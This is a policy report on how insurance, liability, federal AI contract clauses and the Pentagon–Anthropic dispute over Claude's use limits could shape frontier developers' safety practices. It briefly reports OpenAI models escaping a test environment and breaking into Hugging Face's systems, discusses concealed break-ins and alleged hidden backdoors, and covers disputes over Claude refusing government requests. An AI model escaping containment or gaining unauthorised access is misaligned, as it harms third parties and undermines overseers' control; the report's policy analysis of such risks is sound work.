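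Cyber insurers were slow to share data too. Several large ones formed a company to pool their claims data only in 2021. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to start sooner, and note that much of their data would be less sensitive than cyber insurers' data. For example, publishing how often a chatbot invents facts helps hackers less than publishing a security flaw. Schwarcz and Wolff, though sceptical of insurers, also want more incident data, but they want regulators to require companies to report it.

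### Standards tied to AI cover

According to CSIS, AIUC requires its customers to obtain certification under AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Outside evaluators check compliance every quarter, and AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. CSIS does not report whether ElevenLabs had to change anything to qualify, so this example shows that an insurer can set safety conditions but not that the conditions improved safety.

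Munich Re instead agrees with the customer how accurate a particular AI system should be, and pays if the system does worse. This gives it a reason to test the system before selling the policy, as it did with a tool that screens mortgage applications. Other insurers ask about the customer's procedures. Leledakis, the industry trainer, also told Andrews that some look for limits on putting sensitive data into public chatbots, and for a rule that staff call back before acting on a request that might be a deepfake.

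These insurers mostly deal with companies that use AI or build products on it. CSIS names no frontier developer that changed a practice to get cover. Some may have done so privately, but the policies are worth too little to give developers much reason to make costly changes. By the earlier estimate, a $300 million policy like OpenAI's is worth about $15 million a year, less the premium. That might be enough for an insurer to get a few weeks of outside testing, but a developer would give up the policy rather than delay a major model.

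Insurers would have much more leverage if they made safety a condition of ordinary business insurance. Trout writes that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. Anthropic's revenue from business customers is roughly $54 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. If no insurer would sell it those policies without a particular safeguard, refusing to adopt the safeguard could lose it much of that revenue. One insurer could not impose this condition alone, because Anthropic would buy the policies elsewhere, and insurers that agreed to impose it could break competition law. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators, industry bodies and reinsurers should set minimum requirements instead.

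Insurers would also need to understand what they were insuring. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, so underwriters could not examine the model. The broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, warned that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Governments could help by sharing summary scores from their classified tests with insurers, as Trout and colleagues propose.

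### Harms larger than any policy

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a developer's AI causes $1 trillion of harm (the probability is invented). The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

If the developer has a $1 billion insurance policy, the insurer's expected cost is only

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

A premium based on expected claims would therefore reflect one thousandth of the danger. A catastrophe could plausibly cause a trillion dollars of harm. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone, and some experts fear that AI could help someone cause a pandemic. Insurers could not cover such a harm. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of capital to absorb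 losses.

A developer that can't pay for the harm has too little reason to prevent it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could halve the 0.1% risk with a safety measure. The table shows what the measure would be worth to each party.

| Who benefits | Most they can lose | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with a $1 billion policy | $1 billion | $0.5 million |
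| Developer | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $500 million |

If the measure costs $200 million a year, society would gain from it, but the developer would lose money by adopting it. As an essay in Noema points out, the developer would be bankrupt whether the harm was $100 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Managers may have other reasons to care, including their own safety.

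In 2025 Trout thought having to pay $20 billion would probably bankrupt the smaller AI companies, though Anthropic might raise more money. Anthropic could now pay that amount from its reserves. It still couldn't pay for $1 trillion of harm, since its shares would lose much of their value in such a disaster. But Trout thinks being judgment-proof distorts the largest developers' decisions less than their race for market share does. They also invest too little in safety research because competitors can copy the results.

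### Compulsory cover and industry pools

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has proposed making frontier developers buy insurance, using the rules for nuclear power as a model. A developer that needed a policy to operate legally would risk its whole business by refusing an insurer's conditions.

Trout compares two versions of the law. One would make many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. He expects it to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. He prefers a law that would require only the few most advanced developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and would bar them from buying it from their own captives.

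Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would sell coverage of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that hardly any would offer much more than $500 million. If developers could buy $2 billion of coverage at 10%, they would pay $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Developers could afford that, but the government would probably have to help create an insurer willing to sell that much coverage.

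Even a $2 billion policy would expose the insurer to only 0.2% of a $1 trillion harm. The insurer could require almost any safeguard, but it would have little financial reason to require expensive ones. Trout responds that the same precautions often prevent small and large disasters. Suppose the developer in the example also has a 1% yearly chance of a separate $2 billion accident, and one containment measure would halve both risks. The insurer would save $11 million a year in expected claims, compared with $1 million if the measure prevented only the larger disaster. Even $11 million is far below the $500 million the measure is worth to society.

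Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear power companies have one, and it helps them check on each other's safety. AI developers could lend engineers to their own mutual, since those engineers understand the risks better than most underwriters. The mutual could also require every member to take the same precautions, so none would lose business to a less careful rival. If developers refused to cooperate, Trout would have the government make insurers share the risk through a joint association.

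Members could also agree to pay for each other's disasters. Suppose five developers share the first $20 billion of any accident equally. Each would pay $4 billion if one of the others caused a disaster. If each of the other four has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing one, that is an expected cost of about

4 × 0.001 × $4 billion = $16 million a year.

This would be enough to pay for inspectors to visit rivals, though probably not to make anyone give up a profitable race.

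Developers that own their insurer might also prefer low standards. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so if the mutual raises the standard, every member becomes easier to sue. Trout therefore wants developers to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable whether or not they were careless. A company that nobody can sue also has no reason to buy liability insurance. In comments that the Institute for Law & AI (2025) published on a draft report about frontier models in California, legal scholars argued that insurance probably would not work without liability.

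Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers cannot measure developers' relative safety. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards, and charge more as a company deploys its AI more widely. That pricing would discourage reckless expansion even if it did not reward good engineering. Insurers have sometimes judged new risks better than governments. Before the nuclear industry had much experience, insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Later research found the insurers' estimate roughly right.

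### Government as insurer of last resort

The nuclear industry's insurance comes from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover power stations on their own. After an accident, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the whole industry pays up to about $13 billion more, where the act caps its liability. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is needed above the cap, but has not set aside a fixed sum.

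CSIS recommends preparing a similar law for AI, with about $500 million from private insurers, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars and federal money above that. If the fund held $20 billion, the government would have to cover $979.5 billion of a $1 trillion loss. If a loss of that size had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the federal cover would be a subsidy to developers worth almost $1 billion a year, unless they paid for it.

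*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a premium based on the risk they create. The premium would work like a tax on dangerous development, and the government could spend the money on safety. The hard part is estimating the risk, and developers would lobby for a low estimate. An estimate of 0.01% would mean a premium of about $98 million a year, while an estimate of 1% would mean $9.8 billion.

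Catastrophe bonds could help to put a price on extreme AI risk. Investors who buy one receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand reflects how likely they think the disaster is. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue these bonds as a condition of a licence. But investors know much less about the models than developers do, and Trout and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bonds.

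Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison because a reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a fault in a model could harm thousands of companies in different places. CSIS argues that the law would have to define precisely which events count as an AI catastrophe and who decides. Insurers of the drug company Merck spent years disputing whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. A dispute over whether an AI event qualifies could delay payments just as long.

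### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to use punitive damages, which a wrongdoer pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. After a near miss, a court would make the developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked. This could influence a company that could not afford to pay for the disaster if it happened.

Suppose the developer's conduct creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm and a 10% yearly chance of a near miss. To make it face the full expected harm of $1 billion a year, the court would have to charge

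$1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion for each near miss.

A developer worth $100 billion could pay that and would now have a reason to spend up to $500 million a year to halve both risks.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS reports that the break-in caused no substantial harm. If Hugging Face sued and proved a hypothetical $10 million of losses, ordinary damages would barely affect OpenAI. A court that followed Weil would ask what else the models might have done, and how likely that was. Opposing experts could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

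American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than about nine times the victim's losses would seldom be acceptable. In the Hugging Face example, that limit would be roughly $90 million, far short of $10 billion. Large awards for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide such incidents, depriving insurers of the data they need. Some scholars therefore want to limit punitive damages for AI, which would also make liability easier to insure.

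### What has become law

A CSIS review of American, European and Chinese policy up to August 2026 mentions no law that requires frontier developers to insure against AI disasters or pool their risks, or that promises government money for losses above what private insurers cover. The American programme that backs terrorism insurance covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might apply to some attacks that used AI. In March 2026 Chinese ministries called for a reserve system to support insurance for AI and other technologies, but their aim was to speed up adoption.

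Lawmakers have also been reluctant to expand liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. The law he signed a year later instead requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and limits penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

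Connecticut has gone furthest towards the independent checks that insurers need. From July 2027 the state may license up to five private organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety goals it sets. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence if they are sued. The idea came from Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for the CSIS report. Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state will license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on a verifier's work would also lose money if the verifier was too lenient, but only up to the policy limit.

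## Writing conditions into government AI contracts

A government agency can write a safety requirement into its contract for an AI system. Whether the requirement changes the developer's conduct depends on who signed the contract (often a reseller) and on what the agency can do if the seller breaks it.

The main American example is clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) issued in 2026. It sets rules for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. GSA negotiates contracts that other federal agencies, and in many cases states and cities, can order from, so one clause can reach many buyers.

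### How a condition gets into a contract

A federal statute gives GSA the authority to issue regulations that control its relationship with contractors, as GSA noted in an earlier revision of its rules. A new regulation normally goes through a formal process with public comment. For the AI clause, GSA used a quicker method, the class deviation, which tells its purchasing staff to follow new wording in place of the old. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the formal process. GSA could therefore remove the clause about as quickly as it added it.

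The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers (the officials who sign for the government) may add it to older contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA updates its largest set of pre-negotiated contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, by sending every seller the same change. In April, when GSA expected to add the clause sooner, the law firm Bradley (2026) warned that sellers would have 60 days to accept the change or risk losing their contracts. GSA later scheduled the update containing the clause for 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

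Suppose a consulting firm sells the Department of Labor a chatbot that uses a frontier developer's model and runs on a cloud company's computers. The department has a contract only with the consulting firm. To bind the developer and the cloud company, the department makes the firm put the same duties into its contracts with them, which lawyers call flow-down. If the developer refuses, the firm has to find another model or risk breaking its promise to the department.

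BSA, a software trade group, told GSA that contractors cannot make requirements "flow up" to model developers. Revenue figures support this claim. If a consulting firm spends $2 million a year on Anthropic's models, it supplies about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue, so threatening to leave gives it almost no leverage.

The agency then needs proof that the seller has complied. Under GSA's clause, the proof is mostly paperwork, such as copies of the flow-down terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of the seller's checks on them. The government may also run automated tests on the model it has bought. Paperwork is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, but it has some legal force, because a company that knowingly lies to get paid by the federal government can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

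If the seller breaks the clause, the government can suspend use of the model or end the contract. It can also charge the seller for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

### Commercial terms and the March draft

Federal agencies usually buy commercial software on much the same licence terms as other customers, as long as those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the agency's needs. This saves agencies from negotiating every purchase and lets companies sell to the government without rewriting their contracts. AI developers put many of their use limits into these standard terms, so an agency that accepts the terms also accepts the limits.

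GSA's first public draft, released on 6 March 2026, would have reversed this. It came shortly after the government's public break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) observed. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also took priority over any conflicting policy or agreement of the seller or developer. If a developer's terms banned using its model to monitor people's social media posts, an agency could have ignored the ban whenever the monitoring was lawful.

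The draft also barred the system from refusing requests because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies", though it did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block others. Refusals that came from training could have stayed, but a developer might have had to switch off its filters, possibly including those against questions about biological weapons, unless a law required them.

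The draft required all AI to be American and prohibited any component that a foreign company had made, developed or controlled. This could have excluded a system for using one piece of foreign open-source software.

### What changed in June and September

GSA published a second draft on 17 June and the final clause on 28 September. The table compares the three versions. It uses the March text itself, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) for the June draft, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), MeriTalk and FedScoop for the final clause.

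| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those that buy a language model as a material feature and put government data through it |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Sellers must use American-run models as far as possible | Same preference, relaxed for open-source components |
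| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Models must follow the principles | Reasonable efforts to make answers accurate and objective |
| Companies behind the seller | Any "service provider" | Four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a system after termination | Seller pays | Seller pays if it fails to fix the problem after written notice | Seller pays up to 25% of the order |

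The June draft also limited the government's licence to the purposes in the contract and to the model's commercially available features, which removed much of the conflict with use limits. But under the final clause, GSA's terms still override a developer's standard terms wherever the two conflict.

The June draft set separate duties for the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a task, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. In the Department of Labor example, the cloud company would have been the operator, and the consulting firm probably both integrator and service provider. The final clause still mentions these roles but no longer defines them, and Mondaq thought it unclear whether GSA would issue new duties for each.

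More than 75 comments on the June draft helped produce these changes. The contractor group PSC (2026) called the duties for developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) unworkable. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA rewrote the flow-down rules accordingly. The final clause also exempts open-source components and fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights, from the flow-down rules on foreign control. It does not exempt other open-weight models.

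Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had the clearest influence. At a public session in July, she proposed a three-part test for which records about an agency's use of AI deserve protection. The June draft had no such test, and the final clause defines the protected information in nearly the same way as her test, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. The timing and the specificity of her proposal make it likely that she caused this change.

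GSA did not withdraw the clause, as Palantir had asked. Even so, the companies got more from GSA than GSA got from them. They could credibly threaten to sell elsewhere because government contracts are a small part of most large technology companies' revenue, while GSA wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still warned that parts of the final clause could keep technology companies out of the government market.

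### Data, neutrality and dangerous capabilities

Most of the clause protects government data. Sellers may not use the data to train models without permission, must keep it apart from other customers' data, and must delete it when the contract ends. They must report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, but only those that may affect government data. The June draft would have covered incidents anywhere in the supply chain of companies handling that data.

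The neutrality conditions come from a July 2025 executive order, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to change their purchasing rules to match. In the March draft, GSA gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that a model must not favour, but it dropped the example in June. The final clause leaves out the principles, but sellers must still supply documents about them on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content".

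Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know exactly what this phrase meant. This uncertainty makes it hard for a seller to know whether it has complied. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, worried that an official might still use the wording about accuracy and objectivity to put political pressure on a developer, though he thought the shorter clause left less room for this.

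None of these conditions addresses whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, though a few could be adapted to do so. A seller must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. The government may test for "safety" and any other factor it chooses, so it could test for hacking ability. But it would be testing the model as sold, probably after the developer had released it to everyone else.

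Two other budget office memoranda, both from April 2025, also concern agencies' own use of AI. M-25-22 directs agencies to prefer American AI and avoid depending on one seller. M-25-21 directs them to assess and test "high-impact" AI before using it. For example, a benefits office would check whether a system wrongly rejects claims, but the rule would give it no reason to check whether the same model could design a virus.

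The European Union has published optional model clauses for public buyers to add to AI contracts. The fuller version follows the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These include risk management, good training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. A supplier of recruitment software could meet all of them without knowing whether the underlying AI model could help with an attack.

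None of these American or European purchasing rules requires developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Defence or intelligence agencies may require such tests in unpublished contracts.

### Claude for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that all three branches of the federal government could use Anthropic's Claude for $1, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026), citing the news site Nextgov, gives the price as $1 per user. Google offered its Gemini models for $0.47 per agency in a deal due to expire on 15 November 2026.

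Neither price could have covered the cost of running the models. The companies were courting the government, presumably to gain users who would be reluctant to switch later and a respected customer to show to others. GSA therefore had more leverage than the prices suggest. If it had turned down a $1 offer, Anthropic would have lost a dollar of revenue but possibly years of future sales. GSA seems to have used this leverage mainly to save money. It credits AI agreements with about $1.6 billion of the $1.8 billion in savings from its programme of government-wide deals, and neither account of the Claude deal mentions a safety condition.

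Low prices also weaken penalties tied to price. If an agency had ordered Claude for $1 under the final clause, it could have recovered at most 25 cents for removing a failed system.

Discounts on ordinary prices have now replaced the cheap offers. From October 2026, OpenAI charges agencies half its normal rate under a 27-month agreement. Anthropic's $1 deal expired on 31 October, and the company now gives 40% off, which it estimated would save the government $1 billion. At that discount, saving $1 billion would mean paying $1.5 billion for services normally priced at $2.5 billion. The Vanguard USA gives no period for the estimate, but even if the government spent the $1.5 billion in one year, that would be only about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

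Meanwhile, agencies have come to rely more on the products. Anthropic reported that weekly users of its government version had grown about eightfold since February and that roughly 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude. In October the Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to award a contract for Claude without inviting competing bids. An agency that has decided it needs one developer's model will find it hard to threaten to switch to another.

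### A clause on incidents and test results

An agency that wanted to deal with dangerous capabilities could add a short clause of its own:

A government AI contract could require the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours after the developer discovers that any of its models, released or in testing, has gained unauthorised access to a computer system. At least 14 days before a new model becomes available under the contract, the contractor would have to provide the results of the developer's tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and state which tests outsiders ran. The contractor would also have to obtain the developer's written agreement to these terms, whether or not the developer handles government data. If the contractor did not comply, the government could suspend use of the model until it did.

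Paragraph 1 would have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but GSA's clause probably would not have unless the break-in put government data at risk.

The agency could not easily check that it was receiving every notice, because it cannot see inside a developer's test environment. If a developer hid a break-in, the agency would probably learn of it only from the victim, a journalist or an employee. The clause would still help then, because the developer would have broken a dated, written promise and could lose the contract over it.

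Test results are easier to check, because the agency can repeat some of the tests. It would need government scientists to do so, as few contracting officers can judge an experiment on biological risk. The scientists would also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a model that declines to write a computer virus may still be able to write one. The draft clause does not provide for such access, and developers would resist granting it more than they would resist providing a report.

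Paragraph 3 is necessary because GSA's flow-down rule reaches only subcontractors that handle government data. When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may never handle that data. Nvidia's principle makes sense for privacy, but a model's dangerous abilities depend on how the developer trained it. An agency could avoid the problem by buying directly from the developer, as it now can with Claude.

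Suppose a developer expects $500 million a year from the government and could replace $300 million of it, so L is $200 million. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will walk away, p × L is $100 million a year. Paragraph 2 costs the developer little, since developers have usually run such tests already and the 14-day wait delays only the government's access. The developer would probably agree, but the public might be using the model before the agency had read the results.

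To protect the public as well, the agency could require the results 14 days before the model becomes available to any customer. If this held up the release of a model that would add 5% to Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about

$68 billion × 0.05 × 14 / 365 ≈ $130 million.

That is more than Anthropic could expect to lose by refusing, so it would refuse if money were its only concern. The cost would be lower if it could send the results while preparing the release, since developers often finish some tests before release.

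The agency's threat is also more believable if it has another supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to the government at a discount, so a refusal by one of them might not leave an agency without a model. If all three refused, the agency would have to drop the clause or do without their best models. GSA would do better to ask all three at once, while negotiating prices. Google's offer was due to expire in November 2026, but OpenAI's agreement runs until about the end of 2028.

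## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use limits

In the best-documented case so far of a government using its purchasing power against a frontier developer, the Pentagon wanted less caution, whereas the draft clause above is written for a government that wants more. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on what the military could do with Claude, and shut the company out of defence work when Anthropic would not drop the last two.

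### The contract and the demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov, and that July it agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, records much of what happened next. Most of the facts it sets out are undisputed.

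Claude Gov had no filters that could block a request, and its usage policy was looser than the ordinary version's. For example, the military could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

Those two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

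In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told his staff that every contract for AI services must include an any-lawful-use term, which would override developers' own limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

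### The case for each side

The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic ruled out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations.

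The Pentagon's practical argument was about Anthropic's dependability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that at a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also described an Anthropic executive questioning a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. There is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department he had no objection to it. Still, a commander who heard both accounts could reasonably worry that a supplier might object in the middle of a battle.

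The department also argued on democratic grounds that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use force within the law. Thayer (2026) makes this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

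Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of a million people. Its staff could study only a few of them, but a model could work out where each person worships and whom they visit. "All lawful uses" might allow that even if Congress had never considered it.

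Anthropic's reliability argument is a stronger reason for a supplier to set limits than its surveillance argument, because developers usually know a model's weaknesses better than buyers do, although the department also runs its own tests. The surveillance argument concerns what the law should permit, which a company has no special authority to settle, though it can still decline to sell something. Amodei said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

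### The threat and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second would force Anthropic to supply a product that the first treats as too risky to use.

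Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from renting computers to Anthropic.

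Hegseth did not have that power. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyer said at a court hearing that Hegseth's legal authority extended only to the purchases the statute covers.

The formal findings came on 3 March. They relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who called Anthropic a "hostile party" and warned that its models could contain hidden backdoors. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received a letter announcing the designation that day, but did not see the findings until after it had sued on 9 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and applied the ban to defence contractors too.

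Civilian agencies acted faster. On 27 February GSA, which had agreed to the $1 Claude deal, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed them and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. A week after Trump's order, GSA released the draft clause that would have extended the any-lawful-use term to civilian contracts.

Judge Lin suspended the civilian ban on 26 March, and by October Anthropic was offering agencies the 40% discount. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had moved to disable Claude after Trump's order, was by then planning to buy it without competitive bidding.

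### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin set aside one designation. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
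| Whose acts count as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered besides sabotage | Maliciously adding unwanted functions, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, plus extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic was due a hearing | Before the ban | Afterwards was enough |
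| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Congress wrote the first law to deal with hostile forces that might sabotage military computers, and Judge Lin concluded that an American company openly insisting on contract terms was not such a force. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

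Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive but held that FASCSA does not require one. According to National Law Review, he read "manipulate" to include training a model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, a developer that restricts its model out of concern for civilians poses the same legal risk as one that does so to help an enemy.

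The majority also thought the risk was real. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that, because Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. He pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In one documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The majority's worry makes more sense for future models because, although the department tests each new model before approving it, no tests can cover every situation in a war.

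The department's motives mattered to Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for speaking. Judge Lin found that nobody in the department had called Anthropic untrustworthy until the dispute became public, and that the ban came a day after Amodei's public refusal. She thought Michael's continued negotiations suggested that the government wanted to punish the company publicly and then quietly make a deal. The D.C. Circuit majority took the same negotiations as evidence against retaliation. The department had dealt with Anthropic through years of its advocacy on AI safety, and excluded the company only when it refused the contract term.

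Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came so close together that it is hard to tell which caused the ban. A company that had refused the term without commenting publicly would be a better test, but neither court had such a case.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. She argued that a catch-all term at the end of a list should take its meaning from the words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously". If a lease forbade tenants to "vandalise, maliciously damage or otherwise alter" a flat, her approach would still allow a tenant to put up a shelf, but the majority's probably would not.

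She also worried that a contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". According to National Law Review, an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a risk, because it could deny the government access.

FASCSA requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority interpreted this safeguard loosely, accepting that the department could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing its uses of Claude one system at a time.

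Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the department had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that such petitions usually fail, but that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improved Anthropic's chances. On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided.

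### What the ban could cost

The $200 million contract ran for two years, so it could bring Anthropic at most an average of $100 million a year. That was about 0.7% of the company's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion in February 2026. If the department had threatened only to cancel the contract, Anthropic could have refused and lost little revenue.

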